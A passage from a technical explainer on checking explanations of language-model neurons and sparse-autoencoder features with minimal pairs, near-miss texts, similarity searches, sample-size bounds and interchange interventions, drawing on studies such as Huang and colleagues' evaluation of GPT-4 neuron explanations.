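| Token and five preceding tokens | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

The token-only predictor is too broad, and the one with five preceding tokens is much too narrow. Using edits to decide which context matters gives a better balance, but even in the first layer, about a third of the graphs' positive predictions were wrong. The tests used only texts from the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly, so they provide little evidence about weaker activations.

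Foote and colleagues also plotted activation as they removed increasing amounts of context. The average over 100 neurons in a layer declined smoothly, and neurons in later layers needed more context. But the activation of individual neurons typically changed in jumps. One neuron's activation jumped at the words "category: reptiles" and at earlier occurrences of "idae", the ending of scientific names such as "Gekkonidae" (the gecko family). A smooth average can therefore hide sharp boundaries that a minimal pair would reveal.

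The method has two weaknesses that matter for near misses. First, it uses only the substitutions that keep the neuron active, although many of the texts it discards would be the inactive halves of minimal pairs. Saving them would show where a graph is too broad. Second, masking one token at a time can miss redundant triggers. If either "huddle" or "coach" is enough to establish the football context, masking just one of them has little effect, and the program may treat both as unimportant. To detect the redundancy, the program would have to mask each word separately and then both together.

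### When the model's answer changes instead

Some studies use features to choose the edits but measure the model's final answer. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, studied a version of BERT that classifies sentences as positive or negative. They replaced its final layer, which combines many internal features into a decision, with a sparse one that uses only a few. For a sentence classified as positive, they chose a feature that was active on a positive word and replaced that word with one that had the opposite effect on the feature. In one case, "something likable about the marquis" became "something irritating about the marquis".

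These substitutions changed the predicted sentiment 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% of the time with the standard one, which suggests that the sparse layer's decisions depend more on the selected features. But these percentages don't measure how often the edit switched the chosen feature off. Replacing "likable" with "irritating" also changes the sentiment for a human reader, so we would expect many predictions to change whichever feature had guided the choice of word.

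Wong and colleagues also added the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments, which shouldn't have changed the correct label. They tested a classifier that developers had trained to be less biased about identity groups. It labeled the edited comments nontoxic 74.4% of the time with a sparse final layer and 62.2% of the time with its standard final layer. This edit could work because BERT uses the words on both sides of each word. In a left-to-right model, a word added at the end can't change the activations on earlier words, although it can still affect the final answer.

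### Changing a number step by step

A single pair shows that a difference changes the activation, but not whether the change is gradual or sudden. A graded series changes one quantity in small steps and keeps the rest of the text fixed. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) used such series to study Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt was "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", where {X} ranged from safe to dangerous doses.

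They measured directions they call emotion vectors, which are not SAE features. To find them, they had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories about it, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed patterns that were also common in emotionally neutral text. According to a summary by Stanford's Luo Lab, the model's representation of fear became stronger as the dose became unsafe. Hong's *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (2026) found that emotion vectors in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, also respond to changes in numbers.

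Sofroniew and colleagues measured the fear vector's activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply. This colon appears in every version of the prompt and comes after the number, so the number can affect the activation there. Since only the number changes and the words stay the same, the result is good evidence against the idea that the fear vector only responds to frightening words.

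A series like this should also have a control, because the vector might respond to large numbers in general. A researcher could use the same numbers in a harmless sentence, such as "I just walked {X} steps". If the fear vector's activation rises with the dose but not with the number of steps, the size of the number can't be the whole explanation.

In 2020, researchers studying curve-detecting neurons in an image model also used a graded series, drawing artificial curves that varied in orientation and radius. Each neuron activated most at a certain orientation, and its activation fell gradually as the curve rotated away from that orientation.

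### Edits that change more than intended

An edit can remove several possible triggers at once. *UNMASK* (2026) gives an example from a task where a classifier decides whether one statement contradicts another. Its method searches for superficial cues that the classifier might rely on, such as "all" in the first statement and "no one" in the second. For a pair of statements about temples in Nepal, a rewrite removed four such cues and preserved the contradiction. Such an edit can test whether the classifier can do without the cues. But if its answer changed, finding out which cue was responsible would require further versions, each with one cue put back.

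*Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) points out that some grammatical constructions have no close counterpart that differs in only one way. The same is true of many concepts, such as irony, which a researcher can't remove from a paragraph without changing its wording or context. In such cases, it helps to build several imperfect pairs whose edits have different side effects. If the feature switches off in all of them, the side effect of any one edit is unlikely to be the explanation.

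Unnatural text is a further problem, because a feature may respond to the strangeness of the edited version. Hardy and Padó's study shows how hard this is to avoid. They looked for SAE features that detect grammatical errors, using BLiMP pairs in which changing one word makes a sentence ungrammatical. They gave each feature $j$ a score:

$$\Phi_j = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(z_{i,t,j}^{\text{bad}}-z_{i,t,j}^{\text{good}}\right)$$

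Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $z_{i,t,j}$ is the feature's activation at token $t$ of pair $i$. A high score means the feature activates more on the ungrammatical sentences. In a left-to-right model, the tokens before the changed word contribute nothing to the score, because the two sentences are identical up to that point.

Hardy and Padó then set the highest-scoring features to zero. In five of the six models they tested, this made ungrammatical sentences more likely for most of the 13 grammatical phenomena, as it should if the features signal errors. But it usually affected the grammatical sentences too. Only one phenomenon, in GPT-2, passed all three of their tests with statistical significance. They concluded that the features often represent a sentence's general fluency. So a feature can respond to something that a changed word affects indirectly,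 even when thousands of pairs each differ in a single word.

Changes in tokenization are easier to detect. "Tight end" and "TIGHT END" have the same meaning, but the capitalized version may consist of different tokens. If the feature stops activating, it could be responding to the capitals or to the change in tokens. Replacing a number with a longer one causes a similar problem when the new number takes up more tokens and shifts everything after it. In the 2023 Anthropic study, many Arabic characters consisted of two tokens, and the feature for Arabic script typically activated only on the second. A researcher who replaced a one-token character with a two-token one and read the activation at the same position would see no activation on Arabic text. Printing the tokens of both versions first would reveal the mismatch.

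## Finding near misses in existing text

Edited sentences can be odd, such as one about a sailor clinging to the tight end after a storm, and a feature may respond to the oddness. A researcher can avoid this by searching a corpus for natural texts that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. These texts can show that an explanation is too broad, but not which difference from the activating texts matters. It can help to take a near miss from the corpus and edit it one step at a time until the feature activates.

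What a search finds depends on how it measures resemblance. This table gives possible results for the "tight end" feature.

| Where to look | Possible near miss | Error it exposes best | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts with similar meanings | A match report about a quarterback | The explanation covers too much of the right topic | Errors about particular words |
| Texts that activate a feature with a similar direction | A text about wide receivers | The explanation fits a related feature equally well | Distinctions for which the SAE has no feature |
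| Texts that activate a feature often active on the same texts | A report of a touchdown by a running back | The explanation describes something that often accompanies the trigger | Related features that never activate together |
| The same words in another sense | A text about the tight end of a rope | The explanation names the words, but the feature requires a certain meaning | Features that don't depend on particular words |

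### Texts with similar meanings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

This is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

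EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation for the group's Delphi software, describes a search based on embeddings:

1. Record where each feature activates in a large text sample, as for any automatic explanation.
2. Compute embeddings for texts that activate the feature and for texts that don't.
3. Store the embeddings in an index built with FAISS, a software library for fast similarity searches.
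4. Retrieve the non-activating texts whose embeddings are most similar to those of the activating texts.

The setting that turns on the search for near misses also shows some to the model that writes the explanation, so a fair test of that explanation requires different ones.

Ma and colleagues also choose non-activating sentences by similarity, to find ones that an overly broad explanation covers by mistake. Testing explanations this way exposed biases in existing methods. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) describes the problem Ma and colleagues found as a bias toward recall in detection scoring, which favors broad explanations.

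Ma and colleagues also changed the form of the explanations. If a feature responds to two unrelated things, a single phrase covering both may have to be very broad. Their format divides an explanation into components, and a tree-based method refines it over several rounds. They report that both changes improved the explanations.

Searching by meaning works less well when a feature depends on particular words. For the feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the texts most similar to "I won't stop until the job is done" may be about determination and never contain "stop". Those texts can't refute the overly broad explanation "the word *stop*", because it doesn't cover them. Restricting the search to texts that contain "stop" would solve this.

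Some evidence suggests that ordinary embeddings are a poor guide to what features respond to. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, scored features by how well embeddings separated their activating texts from random ones, then compared these scores with how well people could tell activating texts from others. The correlation was 0.42 with an unmodified embedding model and 0.78 after they trained that model on texts that activated another model's features. They suspect that the unmodified model couldn't interpret the marks around activating tokens. Delphi's example settings use a different embedding model, so the figures may not carry over exactly, but the texts an embedding search ranks as most similar are not necessarily the hardest cases for an explanation.

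### Texts that activate a feature with a similar direction

A researcher can also find near misses among the texts that activate similar features. Each SAE feature has a direction, so the cosine formula above can measure the similarity between features too. Features with similar directions often come from feature splitting, in which a general feature in a small SAE becomes several more specific ones in a larger SAE. If a feature for football positions splits into features for tight ends, quarterbacks and kickers, texts about quarterbacks are good candidates for testing the explanation of the tight-end feature.

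In 2024, EleutherAI tried using texts that activate one feature as near misses for another, but its method didn't fully account for features that activate on the same text, so it left the results in an appendix. For example, a text about a quarterback throwing to a tight end may activate both a quarterback feature and a tight-end feature. If the test treats every text that activates the quarterback feature as a near miss for the tight-end feature, a judge who correctly says that this text activates the tight-end feature loses a point.

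Delisle and Tan avoided the problem in their harder test by using only texts on which the tested feature was inactive, up to 50 per feature. They also took the texts for writing and testing explanations from two separate sets of articles, each set with about 500,000 tokens.

They tested random features and the 100 most important features in each SAE, meaning those whose removal most harmed the model's predictions. This table gives the average AUROC over the eight models, with two language models, Qwen and Mistral, in each role.

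| Features | Explainer and judge | Random texts | Harder texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random | Qwen explains, Mistral judges | 0.792 | 0.677 |
| 100 random | Mistral explains, Qwen judges | 0.757 | 0.679 |
| 100 most important | Qwen explains, Mistral judges | 0.634 | 0.568 |
| 100 most important | Mistral explains, Qwen judges | 0.692 | 0.635 |

For the random features, the first combination of explainer and judge did better on random texts, but the difference disappeared on harder ones. The important features already scored lower on random texts. For GPT-2, with Qwen as the explainer, they averaged 0.470 on random texts and 0.411 on harder ones, both worse than guessing. Only the important features of Qwen-2.5-7B, with Mistral as the explainer, averaged higher on harder texts, rising from 0.586 to 0.625.

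The choice of texts also affected a comparison between SAEs. Delisle and Tan trained a second set of SAEs after removing the direction along which the model's activations varied most. When Mistral wrote the explanations, this change raised the average score for the important features of Qwen-2.5-7B from 0.586 to 0.699 on random texts. But the average barely changed on harder texts (0.625 and 0.621). Testing only on random texts would have made the new SAE's important features seem much better explained.

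This search can find only distinctions that the SAE has learned. If a feature fails to activate on phrases in capital letters, but no similar feature responds to capitals, the search is unlikely to reveal that failure.

### Texts that activate an overlapping feature

Two features can often activate on the same texts without having similar directions. Jaccard similarity measures this overlap. If $A_f$ is the set of texts that activate feature $f$, and $A_g$ is the set that activates feature $g$, then

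$$\text{Jaccard}(f,g)=\frac{|A_f\cap A_g|}{|A_f\cup A_g|}$$

Suppose the tight-end feature activates on 100 texts, a touchdown feature activates on 150, and 50 texts activate both. Their Jaccard similarity is 50/200, or 0.25. The 100 texts that activate only the touchdown feature are near misses for the tight-end feature, and they can show that an explanation such as "football scoring plays" is too broad.

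McCann proposed a discrimination score that uses such texts in pairs. It tests whether an explanation helps a judge distinguish a feature from the $k$ features that overlap with it most:

$$S_{\text{disc}}(f,e)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{g\in D(f)}\mathbb{E}_{(t^+,\,t^-)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{J(t^+,e)>J(t^-,e)\}\Big]$$

$D(f)$ is the set of overlapping features and $e$ is the explanation of $f$. The text $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$, and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$. $J(t,e)$ is the judge's estimate of the probability that $f$ activates on $t$, given $e$. The expression in brackets is 1 if the judge gives $t^+$ the higher probability and 0 otherwise. The score is the average of this value over pairs of texts and then over the overlapping features.

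If $f$ responds to tight ends and $g$ to quarterbacks, the explanation "tight ends" should score close to 1. "American football positions" fits both texts equally well, so McCann expects it to score about 0.5. The formula counts ties as failures, so this estimate assumes the judge's probabilities are never exactly equal. A judge that answered only "yes" or "no" would produce many ties, and the broad explanation could score close to 0. Counting each tie as one half would fix this.

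McCann proposed the score but did not run it, so it is unclear how well real explanations would score. The workload looks manageable. With McCann's suggested settings of eight overlapping features and four pairs for each, the judge reads 64 texts per feature, compared with 70 in EleutherAI's original detection test. The score can't separate two features that activate on exactly the same texts, because no suitable pairs exist. It also leaves out related features that never activate on the same text, since their Jaccard similarity is 0.

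The motivation for the score was that many features have the same label. McCann examined 722 features of the models Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labeled by hand, and found only 235 different labels. Of these features, 593 (82.1%) shared their label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features. McCann calculated that knowing a feature's label leaves as much uncertainty about which feature it is as there would be among about seven equally likely features.

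The 82.1% figure is probably not typical of SAE features. The 15 most common labels all concern grammatical gender or the difference between singular and plural, so many of the labeled features were already similar. Some shared labels may also be correct, because a model can represent the same concept in several layers. Of the 106 labels that appeared more than once, 60 applied to features in at least two layers.

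But the experts' notes suggest that more precise labels were often possible. According to the notes, one "plural nouns" feature activates in algebra and another in scientific writing and code. A researcher could test such differences with near misses, such as plural nouns in recipes or news reports for the algebra feature. McCann expects automatic explanations to share labels at least as often as the experts' explanations did, but didn't test this.

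McCann also suggested a correction that takes less compute, which is to divide a feature's detection score by the number of features with the same label. This would reduce a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to less than 0.01. But a researcher could avoid the penalty by rewording each label slightly, without making them more precise. The discrimination score doesn't have this weakness because it depends on the judge's answers instead of the labels' exact wording.

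### The same word in another sense

If an explanation names a word, the most direct near miss is a text that uses the word in a different sense. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) introduced PS-Eval, a test that uses such texts. Its sentence pairs come from Word-in-Context, a collection in which both sentences of a pair contain the same target word. PS-Eval keeps the 1,112 pairs whose target word is a single token for GPT-2 small. The word has different meanings in half of these pairs and the same meaning in the other half.

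In one pair, "space" refers to outer space in one sentence and the gap between someone's teeth in the other. In another pair, it refers to a clearing in a jungle and the gap between the teeth, which the collection counts as the same meaning. For each pair, Minegishi and colleagues checked whether the SAE feature with the highest activation on the target word was the same in both sentences.

| Strongest feature | Same meaning | Different meanings |
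|---|---|---|
| Same in both sentences | True positive | False positive |
| Different | False negative | True negative |

They define specificity as

$$\text{specificity}=\frac{\text{true negatives}}{\text{true negatives}+\text{false positives}}$$

Specificity here has its statistical meaning, applied to sentence pairs. It is the share of pairs with different meanings in which the strongest features also differ.

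Specificity alone can be misleading. An SAE with a different strongest feature for every sentence would have a specificity of 100% without recognizing any shared meanings. This failure would show up in the pairs with the same meaning, all of which would be false negatives. Minegishi and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision and recall. It has to be compared with a suitable baseline, because an SAE whose strongest feature never changed would have an F1 of 0.67, from a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%.

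SAEs with the ordinary ReLU activation function had the highest F1 scores, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK SAEs. This was surprising because researchers had developed JumpReLU and TopK to reconstruct a model's activations more accurately with few active features. So better reconstruction didn't lead to better separation of word meanings. SAEs with more features generally did better, up to a point.

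Specificity was higher in later layers, although reconstruction generally got worse there. It was also higher for the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, than for the output of the MLP. Both results fit the idea that the model gradually works out a word's meaning from context.

PS-Eval grades a whole SAE and doesn't use explanations, but its sentences can help test a single feature. Suppose a feature activates on "space" in a sentence about astronauts, and its explanation is "the word *space*". If the feature doesn't activate on "space" in a sentence about the gap between someone's teeth, the explanation is probably too broad. But the two sentences differ in many other ways, so the researcher also needs other sentences that use "space" in the astronomical sense. If most of those don't activate the feature either, the difference in meaning alone doesn't explain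 the result.

In some of the sentences, such as "The space between his teeth", the context comes only after the target word, so it can't affect GPT-2's activation on that word. The researcher can repeat the word after the sentence and measure the activation on the repeated word.

### Finding the odd text out

Researchers can also use non-activating texts to test whether a feature has a recognizable pattern before anyone writes an explanation. In intruder detection, a person or language model sees four texts that activate a feature and one intruder that doesn't, and tries to identify the intruder. Paulo and Belrose consider a feature interpretable if people can do this, even if they can't describe the pattern in words.

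Each text in the test is 32 tokens long. The four activating texts come from the same tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths, and the intruder text activates some other feature. The software marks the activating tokens in the four texts and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder, so that the number of marks doesn't reveal which text is the intruder.

Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features of the small model SmolLM2 135M. They identified the intruder 64% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the activations were strongest. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older language model, correlated with theirs at 0.83. Ordinary detection scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.48, perhaps partly because detection scores also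 depend on the quality of the explanation.

The intruders were not chosen to resemble the activating texts, so the test can be too easy, just as detection with random texts can be. A harder version would put one text about a quarterback among four about tight ends. If people couldn't identify the intruder, they would probably also miss the difference when writing an explanation from the same activating texts.

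The marks could also reveal which text is the intruder. They fall on meaningful words in the activating texts but may fall on a comma or "of" in the intruder. If the intruder were a near miss, the software could mark the corresponding word, such as "quarterback".

In another version, all five texts activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength from the rest. When one text had among the weakest activations and the other four had among the strongest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B identified the weak one 51% of the time. When one strong activation was placed among four weak ones, it did no better than guessing and sometimes worse. The 51% result suggests that weakly activating texts often differ noticeably from strongly activating ones. Weakly activating texts are therefore a convenient source of near misses for a researcher who counts only strong activations as "on".

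### How many near misses to test

The searches above discard texts that activate the feature. This is useful for finding counterexamples to an explanation, but a researcher can't use the remaining texts to estimate how often similar texts activate the feature, because none of the remaining texts do. To estimate this rate, the researcher should choose candidate texts without looking at their activations, run the model on all of them and count how many activate the feature.

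Suppose 20 randomly chosen texts about other football positions all fail to activate the tight-end feature. If the true activation rate for such texts is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{20}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{20}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.14$$

Even with no activations in 20 texts, the true rate could be as high as 14%. If one of the 20 had activated the feature, the limit would be about 22%.

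A rate of 14% can matter a lot if the near misses are common. In the earlier example, tight ends appeared in 1 context in 100,000 and other positions in 9. If the feature activated on every tight end and on 14% of the other positions, it would activate more often on other positions than on tight ends. This table shows what a researcher could conclude from finding no activations in different numbers of texts about other positions.

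| Texts tested | Highest compatible activation rate | Lowest compatible share of activations on tight ends |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 44% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 69% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 79% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 92% |

The last column counts only activations on football positions. Activations on anything else would reduce the share further.

These limits apply only to the kind of text the researcher sampled at random. Suppose the feature also activates on 30% of texts about defensive ends, which make up 5% of texts about other positions. The activation rate for all other positions is then 1.5%, and a random sample of 20 texts has only a 26% chance of including an activation. If a search favored the word "end", half the texts it returned might be about defensive ends. The rate would be 15%, and 20 texts would have a 96% chance of including an activation. The search is much better at finding the error,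 but the random sample gives a fairer estimate of how common it is. A researcher can do both by sampling each position separately and weighting the results by how often each position appears in the corpus.

The calculation also assumes that the texts are independent. Similarity searches can return several snippets from the same article, and if one of them doesn't activate the feature, the others probably won't either. Twenty snippets from three match reports therefore provide less evidence than 20 snippets from 20 reports, so taking only one from each document is safer.

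## Testing a written explanation on constructed inputs

A corpus may contain few texts that fit a rare explanation, and a search can miss the ones that would refute it. A researcher can instead write new texts that fit the explanation and check whether they activate the neuron or feature. In 2023, Huang and colleagues did this for explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, in what was probably the first systematic evaluation of its kind for neuron explanations. They tested whether each neuron activates on the texts that fit its explanation and on no others, and whether the model uses the neuron's activation to produce its answers.

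### From an explanation to test sentences

An explanation such as "years between 2000 and 2003" refers to years, but a language model receives only text. Huang and colleagues therefore treat an explanation as a set of strings, which includes "2000" and "2003" but also "the year before 2002". The set is infinite because there is always another way to describe the same year, so they tested a finite sample. Testing only the four numerals would not show how the neuron responds to descriptions.

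They built two sets of sentences for each neuron:

1. **To measure precision**, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each one. If the neuron doesn't activate on the word, the explanation may be too broad.
2. **To measure recall**, they searched a large corpus for strings that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fit the explanation. A string that doesn't fit is a false alarm.

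A neuron counted as active if its activation was above zero. For a phrase of several tokens, the test used the neuron's highest activation on any of them.

Huang and colleagues also checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. Most of the mistakes involved explanations about spelling, because GPT-3.5 doesn't have direct access to the letters in a token. They used a pattern-matching program for those explanations instead. They removed incorrect sentences and sentences that fit the explanation on one reading but not another.

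Precision measured on constructed inputs can differ from precision in ordinary text. Suppose the explanation "American football positions" leads to a list of 20 positions, and the neuron activates only on "tight end". The measured precision is 5% because each position counts equally, even if tight ends make up 10% of the positions mentioned in the corpus.

### Results for 300 neurons

Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 they counted whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. Others report about 1,000 such neurons for the original project. Either way, these explanations were among the best available, with scores in roughly the top 0.6%.

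The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50. In other words, about a third of the sentences that fit an explanation failed to activate the neuron, and the explanations covered only half of the activating strings. The two figures combine into an F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The GPT-4 explanations had an average F1 of 0.56. Pairing explanations with random neurons lowered the average to 0.00, so the original explanations contained information about their neurons.

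The F1 scores had a correlation of about −0.1 with the original simulation scores. This may be partly because simulation tests seldom include the texts that would expose an overly broad explanation, as the "2000 and 2001" calculation showed. The narrow range of simulation scores could also weaken the correlation, as correlations usually are weaker over a narrow range and all the neurons scored between 0.8 and 1. Noise in the F1 scores could weaken it further. With 20 sentences, a measured precision of 64% for one explanation has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. The average over 300 neurons is much more reliable than any single neuron's score.

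The activation threshold also affects the results. GPT-4 wrote each explanation from texts that strongly activated the neuron, but the test counted any activation above zero. A higher threshold would exclude weak activations on sentences that don't fit the explanation, which could raise recall. But the neuron would also count as inactive on some sentences that do fit, which would lower precision.

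Explanations based on the form of words, such as their spelling, had an average precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. This may be partly because it is easier to tell which strings form-based explanations cover.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether several neurons together would match an explanation better than one neuron. They chose the neurons whose explanations were closest in meaning to the explanation being tested, and trained a linear probe on their activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that adds up its inputs with learned weights. For comparison, they also trained probes on random neurons.

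| Neurons in the probe | F1, neurons with similar explanations | F1, random neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

Adding neurons improved the scores, but with 16 neurons, using the explanations to choose them hardly helped. A probe can find information about a concept in almost any group of 16 neurons, so a high probe score is weak evidence that each neuron's explanation is right.

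### What the errors looked like

This table gives four of the cases in which a neuron activated on one text that fit its explanation but not on another.

| Explanation | Activates | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "every Wednesday evening" | "Thursday is usually reserved" |
| The word "most" and words related to comparison | "most people" | "the most talented artist" |
| Color-related words | "shades of violet and pink" | "shades of magenta" |
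| Years, specifically four-digit years | "in 1959" | "in 2003" |

These texts are near misses for the explanations, but they aren't minimal pairs, so they only suggest what might be wrong. For instance, "most" expresses quantity in "most people" and comparison in "most talented", but GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right, so the next word can't affect the activation on "most". If the neuron distinguishes the two uses at that word, its activation must depend on earlier text, such as "the". In the color example, the tokenizer split "magenta" into "mag" and "enta", so the neuron may respond to particular tokens instead of colors in general.

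Huang and colleagues found a clearer pattern in a neuron explained as "days of the week". It also activated on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and did not activate on days without "on" before them. A few short texts could test this pattern, and the table shows what three explanations predict for the last word of each.

| Text | "Days of the week" | "Any word after *on*" | "Days and internet platforms after *on*" |
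|---|---|---|---|
| The story appeared on Thursday | Active | Active | Active |
| The story appeared last Thursday | Active | Silent | Silent |
| The story appeared on Google | Silent | Active | Active |
| The story appeared via Google | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| The story appeared on paper | Silent | Active | Silent |

The second and third texts test the original explanation, and the fifth distinguishes between the other two explanations. The activation on "every Wednesday evening" in the earlier table fits neither of those two. If that example comes from the same neuron, "on" is not the only context that activates the neuron.

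They also used minimal pairs to test a neuron whose explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". They wrote sentences such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy", then replaced the adjective with its opposite, here "drastic". The neuron activated about as strongly on the opposites as on the originals. Some of the pairs also differed in later words, but this didn't affect the comparison because they measured the activation on the adjective.

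These pairs show that the explanation is too narrow, but they don't show how much to broaden it. The neuron could respond to any description of the size of a change, whether large or small, or to any adjective in that position. A control such as "The pandemic had a regional impact on the economy" would help distinguish these possibilities.

In a sample of 100 explanations with false alarms, at least six had this problem with opposites. For example, one neuron explained as responding to "below" also activated on "above". Most false alarms had no clear connection to the explanation, although they often formed a coherent concept of their own. Huang and colleagues took this as further evidence that single neurons respond to several concepts.

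### Copying a neuron's value from one prompt to another

An explanation can have perfect precision and recall even if the model doesn't use the neuron. The second test checks whether it does with an interchange intervention, which replaces a value inside the model with the value it had on a different input. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The year after Y is", where Y is a year.

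1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Read the model's answer. If the neuron carries the year and the model relies on it, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

The two prompts are a minimal pair, so only the year can make the recorded activation differ from the original one. The test is also stricter than switching the neuron off, which might produce a wrong answer just by disrupting the model. To pass, the model has to give the specific answer that belongs to the other prompt.

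Let $s$ be the prompt that supplies the activation, $b$ the prompt that receives it, and $z$ the activation of neuron $a$ on $s$. The intervention succeeds if

$$\tau\big(M_{a\leftarrow z}(b)\big)=\tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

where $M(s)$ is a normal run of the model on $s$, $M_{a\leftarrow z}(b)$ is a run on $b$ with the neuron's activation replaced by $z$, and $\tau$ extracts the answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of prompt pairs for which this equation holds.

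The experiments covered six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals. Each concept had two tasks. In one location task, for example, the model had to complete "The capital of Canada is". GPT-2 XL gave the right answer for every word used, so an inability to answer can't explain a failure. Each task had at least 30 words to fill the blank and 256 random pairs of prompts.

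They replaced the activations of many neurons at once, from 1% to 100% of those under study, and compared three ways of choosing them:

- **By explanation:** neurons with the highest-scoring explanations that match the concept.
- **At random:** the same number of neurons, chosen without looking at their explanations.
- **By activation:** neurons that activate strongly on words for the concept and weakly on other words in the test prompts.

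On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as random ones. The only exception was numbers, where they did better than random neurons but much worse than those chosen by activation. The explanations would therefore have been little help in deciding which neurons to edit.

Researchers also need the random group to interpret the accuracy figures. In a task where the answer is "he" or "she", both prompts in a pair may already have the same answer. Unless researchers remove such pairs, replacing an irrelevant neuron's activation would count as a success on those pairs.

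The neurons chosen by activation had much stronger effects. In the first layer, the top 20% accounted for 80% of the effect of replacing them all. That is still more than 1,000 neurons, because each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400. Huang and colleagues found no task in which replacing a single neuron's activation reliably changed the answer. In the middle and later layers, they had to replace neurons in several consecutive layers to see an effect.

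The success of the activation method suggests that contrasts between inputs can help locate influential neurons. The method used both words that fit the concept and words that didn't, while GPT-4 wrote the explanations from activating texts. However, the method also had the advantage of using the test's own prompts.

### Why a neuron can activate without affecting the answer

A minimal pair shows that changing the input changes the activation, but a separate test is needed to see whether changing the activation changes the model's answer. A negative result on that test has two common causes.

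One possible reason that replacing a neuron's activation doesn't change the model's answer is that the neuron's output may not matter for the task. A neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed set of output weights and adds the result to the vector that passes to the next layer. If those weights have almost no effect on the model's choice between "2001" and "2024", replacing the activation won't change that choice. The neuron might help with something else, such as deciding whether to write a comma.

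The other is redundancy. Suppose 100 neurons each carry an equal share of the information about the year. Replacing one neuron's activation changes only 1% of that information, and the other 99 still favor 2024. The model does use the neuron, but a test on that neuron alone can't detect it.

A failed intervention doesn't show that an explanation is wrong about which inputs activate a neuron. A neuron could activate on every mention of a year and nothing else, and still fail the intervention test. The intervention result matters most to people who want to use an explanation to control or edit the model. Precision and recall are more relevant to someone who wants to use the neuron to detect mentions of years.

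### Vague explanations

Many of the GPT-4 explanations, like the tight-end explanation in the detection prompt, don't make clear which texts they cover. Huang and colleagues give the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not cover question marks. More than 30% of the explanations in the GPT-2 XL project contain the phrase "related to". One of these is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean pizza toppings, Italian food or both.

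How an explanation is interpreted can change its score substantially. Suppose a neuron activates only on periods, its explanation refers to punctuation, and a test contains ten periods and ten question marks. The explanation has a precision of 100% if it is taken to cover only periods, but 50% if it is taken to cover question marks too. Removing ambiguous texts avoids an arbitrary decision, but these texts are often near the boundary, where a near miss would be most informative.

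Huang and colleagues suggested writing explanations in a more formal language. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed one with three basic elements. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches all forms of a word, and a "field" matches words in a category, such as colors. The language can also limit a pattern to a context, put elements in sequence, list alternatives or make an element optional. In this language, the best explanation of the tight-end feature would be:

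`@{:context American football:}([:symbol tight end:])`

This makes it clear that the feature requires both the exact phrase and the context.

Boggust and colleagues tested 100 features per layer from three SAEs, one for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma 2 2B. The formal explanations were about as accurate as ordinary ones and shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two ordinary methods. But some vagueness remains, because people can still disagree about whether a text has a football context or whether a word belongs to the field of colors. There is also no element for excluding things, so there is no direct way to write "colors except magenta", the kind of correction that near misses often suggest.

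### Single neurons and an old model

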